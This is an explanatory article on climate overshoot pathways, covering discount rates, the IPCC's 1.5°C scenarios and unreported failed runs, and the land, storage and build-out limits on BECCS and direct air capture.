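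### Fixing the peak instead

Rogelj and colleagues proposed that modellers replace the single limit in 2100 with three settings. The first is the year in which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. The second is how much the world may emit until then, which largely determines peak warming. The third is how much net removal takes place each year afterwards, which determines how fast the temperature falls.

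In the simplified case of an 800 Gt budget, the world could wait seven years before cutting emissions because it could remove carbon later. The new design eliminates that delay because the 800 Gt must cover everything emitted before net zero. The discount rate then has little effect on the temperature path, although it still influences which technologies the cheapest plan includes.

Rogelj and colleagues tested the design in IIASA's MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM model. They set net zero for 2050, 2060 or 2070, followed by net removal of zero to 11 Gt a year. Net removal of about 4 Gt a year was compatible with very different energy systems, with CCS use varying fivefold. But every run without CCS failed, and the lowest peak warming they reached was about 1.6°C. In *How to avoid unfair and risky climate change scenarios*, published by Carbon Brief, the team added that crossing the Paris limits and returning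 later may not be consistent with the text of the agreement.

The remedy has a drawback. As Johansson and colleagues noted, a modeller who fixes the peak, its date and the later decline in advance has not found the least-cost way to meet a temperature target. Whoever chooses the settings now makes those decisions, which seems better when the question is how much risk to pass on to later generations.

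In 2021, nine modelling teams published a comparison of the two designs. For a budget of 500 Gt from 2020, the older design delayed net zero by 5 to 15 years. Across the runs, it raised peak warming by 0.08 to 0.16°C. Avoiding that overshoot lowered near-term economic output by 0.5 to 4.8% in the 1.5°C runs and 0.1 to 1.6% in the 2°C runs, compared with allowing it.

Later the advantage reversed. Once emissions reached net zero in the runs that avoided overshoot, they only had to stay there, so carbon prices levelled off or fell. By 2100, economic output was about 1.2% higher in these runs than in those that overshot, before counting any benefit from a cooler climate. Even these runs removed 5 to more than 10 Gt of carbon dioxide a year at net zero to offset remaining emissions.

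The new design came too late to prevent an overshoot of 1.5°C. The lowest budgets the teams could meet without overshoot were 400 to 800 Gt from 2020, assuming strong policies from that year. If countries did no more than their pledges until 2030, the lowest peak in warming was between 1.61 and 1.89°C, depending on the model. The remaining budget for 1.5°C is less than four years of emissions, but modellers can still use the design to limit how far warming goes above that level.

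### Which discount rate is right

Whether avoiding overshoot is worth its early cost also depends on the discount rate. The nine teams found that most of their 1.5°C and 2°C runs were cheaper overall without overshoot if the rate was below about 2%. At higher rates, overshoot tended to look cheaper.

Modellers have serious reasons for a positive rate. The usual formula is the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + η × g

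Here g is the yearly growth in consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the rate at which the modeller discounts the future simply because it is later. With WITCH's standard values, the discount rate is 1% + 1.5 × 1.6% = 3.4%. More than two thirds of that comes from expecting people in 2080 to be richer, so that paying $200 will hurt them less than it would hurt people today. The other 1%, δ, is the only part that gives their welfare less weight.

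Rates of 5 or 6% come from financial markets. The argument for using them is that money not spent on cuts now could be invested. At 5%, $14 invested in 2026 would grow to about $200 by 2080, enough to pay for the removal. Companies that build power stations also have to earn similar returns, so a model with a 2% rate might exaggerate how fast they would respond to a carbon price. The slow pace of emission cuts so far also suggests that societies give the future little weight, in which case a high rate describes them accurately.

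The investment argument works only if somebody sets aside the $14 and passes the proceeds to the people who have to remove the carbon. No such fund exists on a scale close to what is needed. The argument from company behaviour is better, but it supports a prediction of what firms will do, and a goal-led scenario is not a prediction. Some economists would use one rate for private investment and another for comparing generations, but the models have a single rate for both.

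Emmerling and colleagues recommend a discount rate of 2 to 3%, in line with expert advice for long-term public decisions. At 5%, the cost of climate policy as a share of the economy is about four times as high for people living in 2080–2110 as for those living in 2020–2050. At 2 to 3%, the shares are roughly equal.

They also argue that a high discount rate is inconsistent with the target itself. In models that weigh the cost of cuts against climate damage, staying below 2°C is usually the best option only when the discount rate is low. A government that adopts such a limit has in effect given future people a lot of weight, and using a 5% rate to work out the route gives them less. This argument is persuasive if governments chose the limit by comparing costs and benefits. Many had other reasons, such as the survival of small island states, which don't imply any particular rate. Those reasons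 still make a long overshoot hard to defend, since an island that floods in 2060 gains little from cooling in 2100.

Governments reading the pathways had little chance to weigh these arguments. According to Emmerling and colleagues, the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C hardly mentioned the choice of discount rate, except to say that researchers could assess its effects only to a limited degree.

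## What the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways assumed and which model runs were counted

Most governments saw these calculations in a 32-page summary of the IPCC's 2018 report. *Global warming of 1.5°C* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) used four model runs, labelled P1 to P4, to illustrate different ways of reaching the target. All four end the century at or below 1.5°C, but they differ in how much energy people use, how soon emissions fall and how much carbon dioxide must later be removed.

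### Four routes to the same temperature

P1 assumes that people will need much less energy. P2 describes a cooperative world with healthier diets and well-managed land, where the public accepts only a little BECCS. In P3, society and technology develop much as they have in the past. In P4, the economy grows fast, demand for transport fuel and meat is high, and the pathway relies on BECCS to make up for the emissions.

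| Change from 2010 unless stated | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy demand in 2050 | −32% | +2% | +21% | +44% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 | −58% | −47% | −41% | +4% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 | −93% | −95% | −91% | −97% |
| Nuclear power in 2050 | +150% | +98% | +501% | +468% |
| Overshoot of 1.5°C | under 0.1°C | under 0.1°C | under 0.1°C | over 0.1°C |
| Land for energy crops in 2050, million km² | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
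| BECCS by 2100 | none | 151 Gt | 414 Gt | 1,191 Gt |

The four pathways cut emissions by nearly the same amount by 2050, so they differ mainly before and after that year. P4 makes no cut by 2030. Its net emissions then have to fall by about 5% of their 2010 level every year for twenty years, and BECCS keeps removing carbon until 2100. By then it has removed the equivalent of more than 27 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. Emissions are at a record in 2026, and P4 is the only one of the four that still resembles what has happened.

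The pathways with less BECCS have other demanding assumptions. Between 2010 and 2050, nuclear power grows sixfold in P3, and wind, solar and other non-biomass renewable energy grows fourteenfold in P2. In P1, coal use falls by 78% between 2010 and 2030.

Allen and colleagues said the four pathways were not central estimates. Among the runs with little or no overshoot, the middle half used BECCS to remove between 364 and 662 Gt of CO2 by 2100, so at least three quarters of the runs in this group used more than twice as much BECCS as P2.

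### What the 2018 report warned about

Every run with little or no overshoot used carbon removal, ranging from about 100 to 1,000 Gt of CO2 over the century, or roughly 2 to 23 years of present emissions. P1 is near the bottom of the range because it relies on new forests alone. The range excludes P4 because its overshoot is higher.

The summary warns that removing several hundred gigatonnes would run into many practical and environmental limits. In the pathways, BECCS removes up to 8 Gt a year in 2050, and forests and other land use remove up to 11 Gt. The studies the IPCC reviewed put the potential at no more than 5 Gt a year for BECCS and 3.6 Gt for new forests. The summary also warns that reversing an overshoot of 0.2°C or more might require removing carbon dioxide faster and in larger volumes than the world can achieve.

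In the full chapter on the pathways, *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with 1.5°C in the Context of Sustainable Development*, Rogelj, Shindell and colleagues (2018) more bluntly call carbon dioxide removal at scale "unproven" and describe reliance on it as a major risk to meeting the 1.5°C target.

A government that read the whole report would have seen these warnings, but the IPCC did not say which runs the warnings ruled out. It kept runs that exceeded its own estimates of what was possible, and counted them equally with the others in its ranges.

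### How P1 does without BECCS

P1 comes from a 2018 study by Arnulf Grubler and colleagues, who started from what people use energy for, such as heating, travel and appliances, and estimated how much energy each use would take in richer and poorer countries by 2050. In this pathway, buildings and vehicles become much more efficient, people share vehicles more often, and one device does the work of several. As a result, the world uses about 40% less energy in 2050 than in 2018 (32% less than in 2010), even though population and incomes grow.

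A formula from *All options, not silver bullets, needed to limit global warming to 1.5 °C*, by Warszawski, Kriegler and colleagues (2021), helps explain why this makes BECCS unnecessary:

net emissions = (carbon per unit of energy × energy demand) + industrial processes + land use − removal with underground storage

Suppose that by 2050 the world has cut the carbon emitted per unit of energy by 75%. Starting from about 38 Gt of fossil emissions a year, that leaves:

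with unchanged demand: 38 × 0.25 = 9.5 Gt

with 40% less demand: 38 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 5.7 Gt

The lower demand avoids almost 4 Gt a year that would otherwise have to be removed. It also makes the first factor easier to reduce, because a smaller energy system needs fewer new wind farms and power lines.

It is unclear whether demand can fall that far. Natalie Mahowald, a climate scientist at Cornell University and a lead author of the 2018 report, told Eos, a science magazine, that the required reductions "are profound" and that the world had not managed them even during the pandemic, when emissions fell by only around 6%. Lockdowns are a poor test, though, because they stopped people from travelling, whereas Grubler's team assumed that people would travel as much as before, or more, using less energy. Energy demand has kept rising since then, which is better evidence against P1, because the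 pathway requires demand to be 15% below its 2010 level by 2030.

P1 shows that the 1.5°C target could be met without BECCS, at least in one model and from a 2018 start. A government that disliked BECCS could have reduced demand instead, but it would have needed to start at once.

### The runs that found no solution

The IPCC's collection for the 2018 report contained 414 model runs. Of these, 53 met the 1.5°C target with little or no overshoot, and another 37 met it after a higher overshoot. No run had more than a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C throughout the century.

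Such numbers leave out failed attempts, so they can't be read as the odds of meeting a target. When a model finds no way to meet the target, the modellers have no pathway to submit.

Some failures did get into print. Rogelj and colleagues describe a study in which teams with six models tried to reach 1.5°C under five storylines about how societies might develop:

| Storyline | Models that reached 1.5°C |
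|---|---|
| Shift towards sustainability | 6 of 6 |
| Past trends continue | 4 of 6 |
| High inequality | 1 of 3 |
| Fast growth based on fossil fuels | 2 of 4 |
| Rivalry between regions | none |

Excluding the last storyline, 6 of 19 attempts failed, for plausible reasons. Where inequality is high, for example, governments have less control over land use, and two models that could reach 2°C could not reach 1.5°C. But someone who looked only at the submitted pathways would see 13 successes and wouldn't know that about a third of the attempts had failed.

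The teams in this one study reported their failures. Nobody has published a count for the whole collection, so the overall failure rate is unknown.

Repeated submissions distort the collection further. For example, if eight of ten teams fail to meet a very strict target and the other two submit 15 variants each, the collection gains 30 pathways that meet the target, all from two models.

Rogelj and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They call the collection an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that they used whatever studies were available, and they say that its ranges have no statistical meaning. They also distinguish what the pathways have in common from what the target requires. Yet the report's best-known figures, a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions between 2010 and 2030 and net zero around 2050, are typical values from this collection.

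Companies can also use such counts to promote a product. Drax is a British power company that burns wood and hopes to sell carbon removal. Its *Evaluating global CDR uptake in modelled scenarios* (2025) points out that 514 of 541 pathways compatible with the Paris Agreement (95%) include BECCS. That share reflects which technologies modellers included and what they assumed about costs, as Drax partly acknowledges. It isn't the probability that the world will need BECCS or be able to build it.

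Leaving out the failed runs makes the target look easier than it was, but some of the models' other flaws make it look harder. None of the runs supplied the world with renewable energy alone, although a growing number of separate studies did. Detailed studies of industry, buildings and transport also found larger possible emissions cuts by 2030 than some of the 2°C pathways used. A failed run might therefore mean that the target was out of reach, or only that the modellers were too pessimistic about solar power. Outsiders cannot check which without a record of the failures.

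### Which pathways survive a reality check

Warszawski and colleagues did the sorting that the IPCC had left undone. They took the 53 runs with little or no overshoot and dropped three that lacked data on energy. For the remaining 50 they examined five ways of limiting warming, and used published studies to set two limits for each:

| In 2050 | "Reasonable" up to | "Challenging" up to |
|---|---|---|
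| Removal with underground storage, per year | 3 Gt | 7 Gt |
| Removal by forests and soils, per year | 2.5 Gt | 8.6 Gt |
| Cut in carbon per unit of energy since 2018 | 75% | 93% |
| Cut in energy demand since 2018 | 0% | 40% |
| Cut in methane emissions since 2018 | 54% | 67% |

They called anything beyond the second limit "speculative".

None of the 50 runs was reasonable on all five counts. The most common problem was carbon removal with underground storage, mainly BECCS, which only 10 runs kept within 3 Gt a year. On each of the other counts, at least 20 runs were reasonable. When the team allowed challenging levels, 22 runs passed, but two emitted more than the carbon budget for 1.5°C. Every run that avoided overshoot completely was speculative on at least one count.

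P1 and P3 passed. P2 failed because it cuts methane by 80%. P4 failed because it relies on 16 Gt of removal a year in 2050, more than twice the higher limit. Elmar Kriegler, one of the team's leaders, had earlier led the work on the fossil-fuelled storyline behind P4, so the assessment came partly from within the modelling field.

The results depend on where the team set the limits. Its upper limit for cutting energy demand is 40%, exactly the cut in P1, so P1 could hardly fail on demand. Grubler's study is one of the two sources the team cites for that limit.

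The test was lenient in other respects. It covered only 2050, so a run could pass and still build most of its BECCS later. In some of the IPCC's runs with little or no overshoot, BECCS removes 16 Gt a year by 2100. The team also set separate limits for BECCS and forests, although both need land. Heleen de Coninck, a coordinating lead author of the 2018 report who was not involved in the appraisal, told Eos that competition for land would probably make even fewer runs feasible. De Coninck also said the models had been "overusing" BECCS.

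The remaining 20 runs all emitted 15 to 22 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2030, and this mattered more than any single technology. Kriegler warned in 2021 that after a couple more years at then-current emission rates, the target could no longer be called attainable. Emissions in 2026 were 43.3 Gt, so they would have to fall by about half in four years just to reach 22 Gt, the top of the range.

### How the IPCC's authors answered their critics

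Many experts had raised doubts about BECCS before the 2018 report came out. The IPCC publishes every comment on its drafts with the authors' replies, and this report received about 40,000 comments. *Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process* (2021), a study by researchers at Linköping University in Sweden, covers all 717 comments on the drafts of the summary and two chapters that mentioned BECCS. Critics mainly complained that the draft was biased towards BECCS, was unrealistic, rested on doubtful assumptions and neglected the alternatives.

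The IPCC authors accepted many of the comments and clarified what was uncertain. When they rejected a criticism, they tended to answer in one of four ways:

- they lacked the space or the capacity to deal with it
- it called for a judgement about policy, which the IPCC's mandate rules out
- it did not rest on the kind of science the IPCC assesses
- the uncertainty was no worse than in other areas

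The Linköping team concluded that the changes did not address the central objection that the report presented BECCS as workable at enormous scale.

The first two answers are easier to defend than they may sound. The IPCC has to summarise the existing research, and most published 1.5°C pathways used BECCS. Its rules also require it to be neutral on policy, and deciding which pathways are realistic is partly political. But leaving the pathways unsorted was not neutral either, because a run with 1,000 Gt of BECCS appeared in the IPCC's ranges on the same terms as one with none, which gave it some of the IPCC's authority.

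The study cannot show how often IPCC authors dismissed good arguments, because it derived its four types of answer only from rejected or partly rejected comments and did not check whether the promised changes appeared in the final text. The published report does contain plain warnings about carbon removal.

### From 1.5°C to a peak of 1.7°C

The IPCC received more than 2,000 pathways for its Sixth Assessment Report of 2022. Of these, 1,202 had enough detail to estimate their warming, and the IPCC sorted those into eight categories. The strictest, C1, contains 97 pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. C2 contains 133 that return to 1.5°C after a high overshoot, and C3 contains 311 that are likely to stay below 2°C. Together, these three categories contain the 541 pathways that Drax counted.

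High-overshoot runs made up 41% of the 1.5°C pathways in 2018 and 58% in 2022. A rise like this is expected after four more years of high emissions, but different teams also submitted different runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The IPCC also replaced P1 to P4 with five new illustrative pathways. Each has a main theme: renewable energy, low energy demand, heavy use of carbon removal, sustainable development, or a slow start followed by faster cuts. The new set made the choice between carbon removal and lower demand easier to see, but it did not show which of the five governments could carry out.

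By 2026 the strictest category was out of reach. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which measures the gap between countries' plans and the Paris targets every year, said in October that the opportunity to meet 1.5°C without a larger overshoot had "been lost". UNEP therefore adopted a new benchmark scenario. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints the agency's text, this scenario has a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The scenario requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The latest national pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by 11 to 15%.

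The change of benchmark also made the gap look smaller. Counting all greenhouse gases, 2035 emissions under the pledges would be 25 Gt above the old 1.5°C scenario but only 16 Gt above the new one, and none of that 9 Gt difference comes from emissions cuts. UNEP had a good reason to switch, because the old scenario assumed cuts from 2020 that never happened, so countries could no longer follow it. But anyone comparing the gap from one year to the next could mistake the change of scenario for progress.

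Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary*, published on 11 November 2026 during that year's climate talks, presents a similar pathway. In it, governments rapidly phase out fossil fuels and cut methane deeply, and warming peaks at 1.7°C by mid-century and falls below 1.5°C by 2100. Climate Analytics and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an earlier version in November 2025, which updated scenarios from the Sixth Assessment Report. Climate Action Tracker (2025), a project that rates countries' climate policies, reports that in the earlier version carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero before 2050, total greenhouse gas emissions do so in the 2060s, and substantial carbon removal follows.

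"Feasible" is a strong word for this pathway. The IPCC warned in 2018 that the carbon dioxide removal needed to reverse an overshoot as large as 0.2°C might not be achievable. Deep methane cuts would provide part of the cooling, so less carbon dioxide would have to be removed than the 440 Gt required if removal did all of it. The pathway also assumes that governments will act much faster than they have promised to. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 1.9°C if countries keep every promise they have made, including their net-zero targets.

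In *Preserving carbon dioxide removal to serve critical needs* (2025), Drew Shindell and Rogelj, who coordinated the 2018 chapter with Kejun Jiang, examined 81 least-cost pathways that exceed 1.5°C and come back. In 78 of them, offsetting the emissions that are hardest to eliminate and reversing the overshoot would together use all the carbon dioxide removal that the world can sustainably provide, leaving none of the reserve that Schleussner and colleagues recommend.

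SWP's *Overshoot*, a paper from a German foreign-policy institute, argues that governments now have to decide whether to stabilise warming between 1.5°C and 2°C or bring it back down. The pathways being prepared for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report will let climate scientists compare ways of bringing warming back down. Van Vuuren and others have designed a set of seven. One, Very Low, cuts emissions as fast as its designers consider plausible, to keep the overshoot small. Another, Low to Negative, cuts them more slowly at first and relies on large net removal later in the century.

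## How much carbon removal land, storage and construction speed allow

Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) estimate in the third edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* that people already remove about 2.2 Gt of carbon dioxide from the air each year, nearly all of it by growing trees. That is roughly 5% of what they emit. BECCS and direct air capture, which most pathways need to bring warming back to 1.5°C, together removed about half a million tonnes in 2025, while forests removed over 4,000 times as much.

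### What the world removes now

A breakdown by method comes from Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, a chapter of the same report (CDR stands for carbon dioxide removal):

| Method | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| New and regrowing forests (average for 2014–2023) | 2,200 |
| Biochar (2025) | 1.46 |
| BECCS (2025) | 0.51 |
| Burying plant material (2025) | 0.05 |
| Direct air capture (2025) | 0.0015 |

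Biochar is charcoal made by heating plant material with little air, and it breaks down slowly in soil. Direct air capture removed 1,500 tonnes of CO2, which the world emits in about one second.

The forest figure comes from models, because nobody can directly measure how much of a forest's growth people caused. Three models give 1,800 to 2,600 million tonnes. The true figure is probably below their average, since the models leave out fires and droughts. The forest figure has hardly changed since the mid-2010s. Subtracting it from the 43.3 Gt that the world emits would count forest regrowth twice, because the Global Carbon Project has already subtracted it from that total.

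In the most ambitious of the new scenarios in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026), total removal reaches 8.8 Gt a year by 2050 in the middle case. Removal by forests and other familiar methods would have to more than double, and removal by new methods would have to grow from 0.002 Gt to about 3.5 Gt a year. P4, the BECCS-heavy pathway from the IPCC's 2018 report, reaches 16 Gt a year by 2050.

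### Land, food and water

A rough calculation shows how much land BECCS needs. Suppose an energy crop yields 10 tonnes of dry matter per hectare each year. About half of that is carbon, each tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns, and the operator captures 90%:

10 × 0.5 × 3.67 × 0.9 ≈ 16.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

Removing 1 Gt a year then takes about 60 million hectares, the area of Ukraine. Removing 10 Gt takes 600 million hectares, almost twice the area of India. On poor soil that yields only 5 tonnes a hectare, both areas double. Irrigation and fertiliser would raise the yield, but irrigation takes water from rivers and food crops, and making fertiliser causes emissions.

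P4 sets aside 720 million hectares for energy crops in 2050. At 16 Gt a year, that means removing 22 tonnes per hectare, a third more than in the calculation above. Straw, sawdust and other residues, which need no land of their own, probably explain much of the difference.

Another way to estimate the limit is from the biomass supply. Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues cite 100 to 150 exajoules a year as the level at which biomass use may stop being sustainable. A tonne of dry biomass holds about 18 gigajoules, so if all of it went to power stations that capture 90% of the carbon, they could remove 9 to 14 Gt of CO2 a year. In practice they would get much less biomass, because people also want it for heating, cooking and materials. Factories that turn biomass into liquid fuel also capture a smaller share of the carbon, since much of it stays in the fuel and returns to the air when the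 fuel burns.

Deprez and colleagues (2024) argued in the *Science* article *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal* that the IPCC's upper estimates for BECCS and new forests took too little account of sustainability limits. They warned that removal near those levels would put biodiversity, food supplies and fresh water at high risk.

How much land is left for carbon removal depends heavily on what people eat. In the most ambitious of the 2026 scenarios, cropland in 2100 ranges from 530 to 1,800 million hectares, depending on the model. The low figures come from assuming higher yields and diets with less meat. If those changes don't happen, energy crops will compete with food crops for land.

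Direct air capture needs little land but a lot of energy. In scenarios where governments delay strong climate policy by ten years, capturing and storing carbon takes a median of 5.4% of the world's final energy by 2100, and 17% in the most extreme run. Both figures include the energy used for carbon capture and storage on fossil fuels.

### When burning biomass removes nothing

A BECCS facility removes carbon only if the stored carbon would otherwise have returned to the air, or if plants take up extra carbon to replace it. Straw usually meets the first condition because it rots within a few years when farmers leave it on the field.

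When the fuel is trees, removal depends on regrowth. Suppose an operator fells trees that hold 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, burns them and captures 90 tonnes. The other 10 tonnes enter the air. New trees on the same land take up those 10 tonnes and then more, but removal reaches the full 90 tonnes only when they hold as much carbon as the old ones did. That can take decades, and the old trees might have kept growing in the meantime. If the owner turns the land into pasture instead, the process removes nothing.

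Smith and colleagues classify carbon from wood as a transfer from one store to another, because the trees took it out of the air in earlier years. About two thirds of the biochar total is this kind of transfer. No operating BECCS plant burns wood, but at least 16 planned plants list it as a fuel.

All three BECCS plants that Smith and colleagues count ferment crops into ethanol. Whether such a plant removes carbon depends on what the calculation includes. If the plant would have made ethanol anyway, only the emissions from capturing and burying the carbon dioxide count against it, and they cancel 2 to 13% of the removal. A calculation that also covers farming, land clearance and the plant's own fuel can show net emissions instead. In one study, an ethanol system emitted 1.68 tonnes for every tonne it captured.

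Both approaches can be correct. The first measures the benefit of adding capture equipment to an existing factory. But a pathway that increases BECCS ten-thousandfold requires new factories and new fields, so their emissions have to be counted too. Replacing fossil fuels in the factories would improve the result considerably.

Smith and colleagues also exclude three plants that together capture 0.47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because their operators pump it into oil fields to force out more oil. Building and running direct air capture plants causes emissions, so the net removal is between 23 and 90% of the amount captured.

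### Room underground

Operators store carbon dioxide by injecting it into porous rock, usually more than a kilometre down and beneath a layer that gas cannot easily pass through. Some estimates have put the available space at more than 10,000 Gt, which would make storage practically unlimited.

Gidden, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage*, estimated a limit of about 1,460 Gt. They began with a world map of sedimentary basins, where suitable rock occurs, and a technical potential of almost 11,800 Gt. They then excluded areas where storage would be risky or impractical: places near towns, protected areas, the polar regions, zones with a high risk of earthquakes, rock at unsuitable depths, very deep water and disputed seas. These exclusions removed almost 90% of the potential.

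The result depends on the limits the team chose, such as the minimum distance between an injection site and a town. Other reasonable limits give totals from 1,290 to 2,710 Gt. Storage in volcanic basalt, where carbon dioxide turns to stone, could add to the total, but operators have tested it only on a small scale.

Even if the world used the whole 1,460 Gt for removal, it would lower the temperature by only about 0.7°C:

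1,460 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.66°C

Burying carbon from coal plants and cement works takes up some of that space. Cooling the planet by 0.2°C would require 440 Gt of net removal, which would use 30% of the space if all the carbon went underground.

Most pathways stay within the limit until 2100. In the 2026 scenarios, operators store a median of 376 Gt between 2025 and 2100 if governments act at once, and 603 Gt if they wait ten years. Injection continues after the models end in 2100. In the delayed scenarios, operators are storing about 15 Gt a year by then, which would fill the remaining 857 Gt in another 57 years. With immediate action, they are storing 7.5 Gt a year, and the remaining space would last about 145 years. Some regions would run out much sooner. In older IPCC pathways, storage in Asia exceeds the region's limit before 2100.

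Modellers have begun to use the new estimate. *Exceeding prudent limit for geological carbon storage*, part of a set of criteria from the IAMC, the association of integrated assessment modellers, treats storage of more than 1,290 Gt between 2020 and 2100 as a medium concern and more than 1,460 Gt as a high concern.

### How fast removal would have to grow

Over the next few decades, construction is a tighter limit than storage space. The yearly growth that a target requires is:

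growth rate = (final amount ÷ starting amount)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

A hundredfold increase in 25 years therefore requires:

100^(1/25) − 1 ≈ 20% a year

The industry has to grow by a fifth every year for 25 years. In the last year alone, it has to add capacity equal to 17 times its original size.

The new removal methods need to grow much faster than that. Going from 2.04 million tonnes in 2025 to 3,500 million in 2050 is a 1,700-fold increase, or 35% a year. Growth has to be fastest in the first years. To match the most ambitious scenarios, the new methods have to remove 70 million tonnes in 2030, which means doubling every year until then.

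They grew by an average of 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, according to Smith and colleagues. That rate looks just high enough, but growth slowed to about 21% a year from 2023 to 2025, when the total rose from 1.4 to 2.04 million tonnes. A pause at one large plant explains part of the slowdown, and without it the rate would have been about 29%.

Plants now operating or under construction would bring capacity to 8.4 million tonnes in 2030 if everything works, about an eighth of what the scenarios need. If capacity then grew by 35% a year, it would reach the amount needed seven years later.

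### What past projects and technologies suggest

A growth rate alone doesn't show whether that growth is possible. In *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024) used the history of CCS and of other technologies that depended on government support to estimate an upper limit on CCS growth. Their limit covers all CCS, most of which captures carbon from fossil fuels and industry. BECCS and direct air capture made up a tenth of planned capacity, but they need the same pipelines and storage sites as other CCS.

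For the years to 2030, they used the record of failed projects. Of the CCS capacity that companies planned between 1972 and 2018, 88% never came into operation. In the power sector, the failure rate was over 90%. At the end of 2022, the world could capture 0.04 Gt a year, and companies planned to add about 0.30 Gt by 2030. The expected capacity is then:

capacity in 2030 = existing capacity + planned additions × (1 − failure rate)

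| Assumption | Capacity in 2030, Gt a year |
|---|---|
| Plans fail as often as in the past (88%) | 0.07 |
| Adjusted for today's mix of projects (76%) | 0.11 |
| Plans fail as often as early US nuclear plants did (45%) | 0.20 |
| The same, and companies double their plans by 2025 | 0.37 |

Kazlou and colleagues took the last figure as the upper limit. The middle value for the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways is 0.9 Gt, more than twice that limit.

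For 2030 to 2040, they assumed that CCS would grow as fast as wind, solar or nuclear power did at a similar stage. In the most favourable comparison, nuclear power grew by 28% a year. At that rate, CCS would grow almost twelvefold, from 0.37 to about 4.3 Gt a year. For the years after 2040, they compared the most CCS capacity added in any one year, relative to market size, with the peak of nuclear construction in the 1970s and 1980s.

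They then tested 641 pathways from the IPCC's latest collection. Only 10% stayed within all three limits (14% of the 2°C pathways and 4% of the 1.5°C pathways). Only one 1.5°C pathway with little or no overshoot passed, and it had very low energy demand and no CCS. Nearly all the pathways that passed captured less than 600 Gt by 2100.

This leaves little room for BECCS. P3 removes 414 Gt with BECCS by 2100, more than two thirds of those 600 Gt, which would leave less than 200 Gt for all fossil and industrial CCS. P4 would need almost twice the 600 Gt.

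Three quarters of the 1.5°C pathways failed the test because they had too much CCS in 2030. Kazlou and colleagues found that starting late leaves a smaller industry to expand, and that a pathway's capacity in 2040 is closely related to its total for the century. A late start therefore makes it harder for a country to catch up, even though one year's shortfall matters little to the climate.

The result also depends on which technology CCS is compared with. They tried a much more favourable comparison with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from power-station smoke and spread quickly once governments required them. If companies doubled their plans, every project succeeded and CCS grew as scrubbers did, the total could reach about 1,100 Gt by 2100. They consider this highly unrealistic, since a scrubber needs no pipeline or storage site. Even the main comparison, with nuclear power, may be generous.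 Nuclear power grew quickly during the oil crises because countries needed electricity, while a plant that buries carbon dioxide usually has nothing to sell unless a government pays for it or taxes emissions.

### Plants in operation and plants on hold

The largest BECCS plant belongs to ADM, an American agricultural company that makes ethanol in Decatur, Illinois. Fermentation gives off almost pure carbon dioxide, so capture is relatively easy. In a normal year the plant stores about 430,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. ADM stopped injecting in October 2024 after detecting fluid moving in the storage reservoir, and restarted in September 2025. Smith and colleagues estimate that the plant stored only 140,000 tonnes in 2025. They calculate that without the pause, the world's BECCS total that year would have been 0.8 million tonnes instead of 0.51 million.

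A much larger American project has yet to start. Summit Carbon Solutions planned to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota for burial. Local people opposed the pipeline, and in 2025 the company suspended construction until 2028. The first edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* had used company announcements to project that removal by new methods would grow from 1 million tonnes in 2022 to over 11 million in 2025. The actual figure was 2 million, largely because of the delay to Summit's project.

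Direct air capture has fallen short even where companies finished the plants. Orca, which the Swiss company Climeworks runs in Iceland, can capture about 4,000 tonnes a year, and the report's second edition assumed that it did so in 2023. Official credit records later showed far less. Smith and colleagues now put the 2025 total for direct air capture at 1,500 tonnes, which they describe as an 18-fold increase since 2023. This implies that Orca removed only about 80 tonnes in 2023. The 2025 total includes Mammoth, a larger plant that Climeworks opened in 2024. Both plants still run below capacity, though their output is rising.

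The next test of BECCS will be in Sweden, where the energy company Stockholm Exergi plans to start storing carbon from its bioenergy plant in 2028. *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swedish government will pay the company 20 billion kronor (about $2 billion) over 15 years once storage begins. The plant produces heat and power, so it is closer than an ethanol factory to the BECCS assumed in the models. In the United States, government support for carbon removal has become less certain. The government set aside $3.5 billion for four large direct air capture projects and awarded $1.2 billion to two of them in 2023, but in April 2026 it was unclear whether any of the four would get the money.

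Removal is also expensive. Edwards and colleagues give expected costs ranging from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne, depending on the method. For most methods, the upper estimate is above $200, far more than companies now pay to emit a tonne in any major carbon market.

### The case for faster growth

A technology can still grow large after its early projects do poorly. Solar power was also once expensive and rare, and its later growth surprised most modellers. Nemet and colleagues collected growth rates for 181 technologies to see how unusual the removal targets are. One proposed goal, 30 million tonnes of removal from new methods by 2030, requires 57% growth a year from the 2023 level. Mobile phones, lithium-ion batteries and internet traffic all grew faster. Removal grew slowly over the following two years, so the goal now requires about 71% growth a year.

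Edwards and colleagues made a similar comparison for later decades. If the new methods grew from 2025 levels as solar power did from 2004, they would remove 1,100 million tonnes in 2045. If they grew as electric car sales did, they would reach 3,400 million tonnes in 2037, close to what the scenarios need in 2050. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the required growth is "very fast but not unprecedented".

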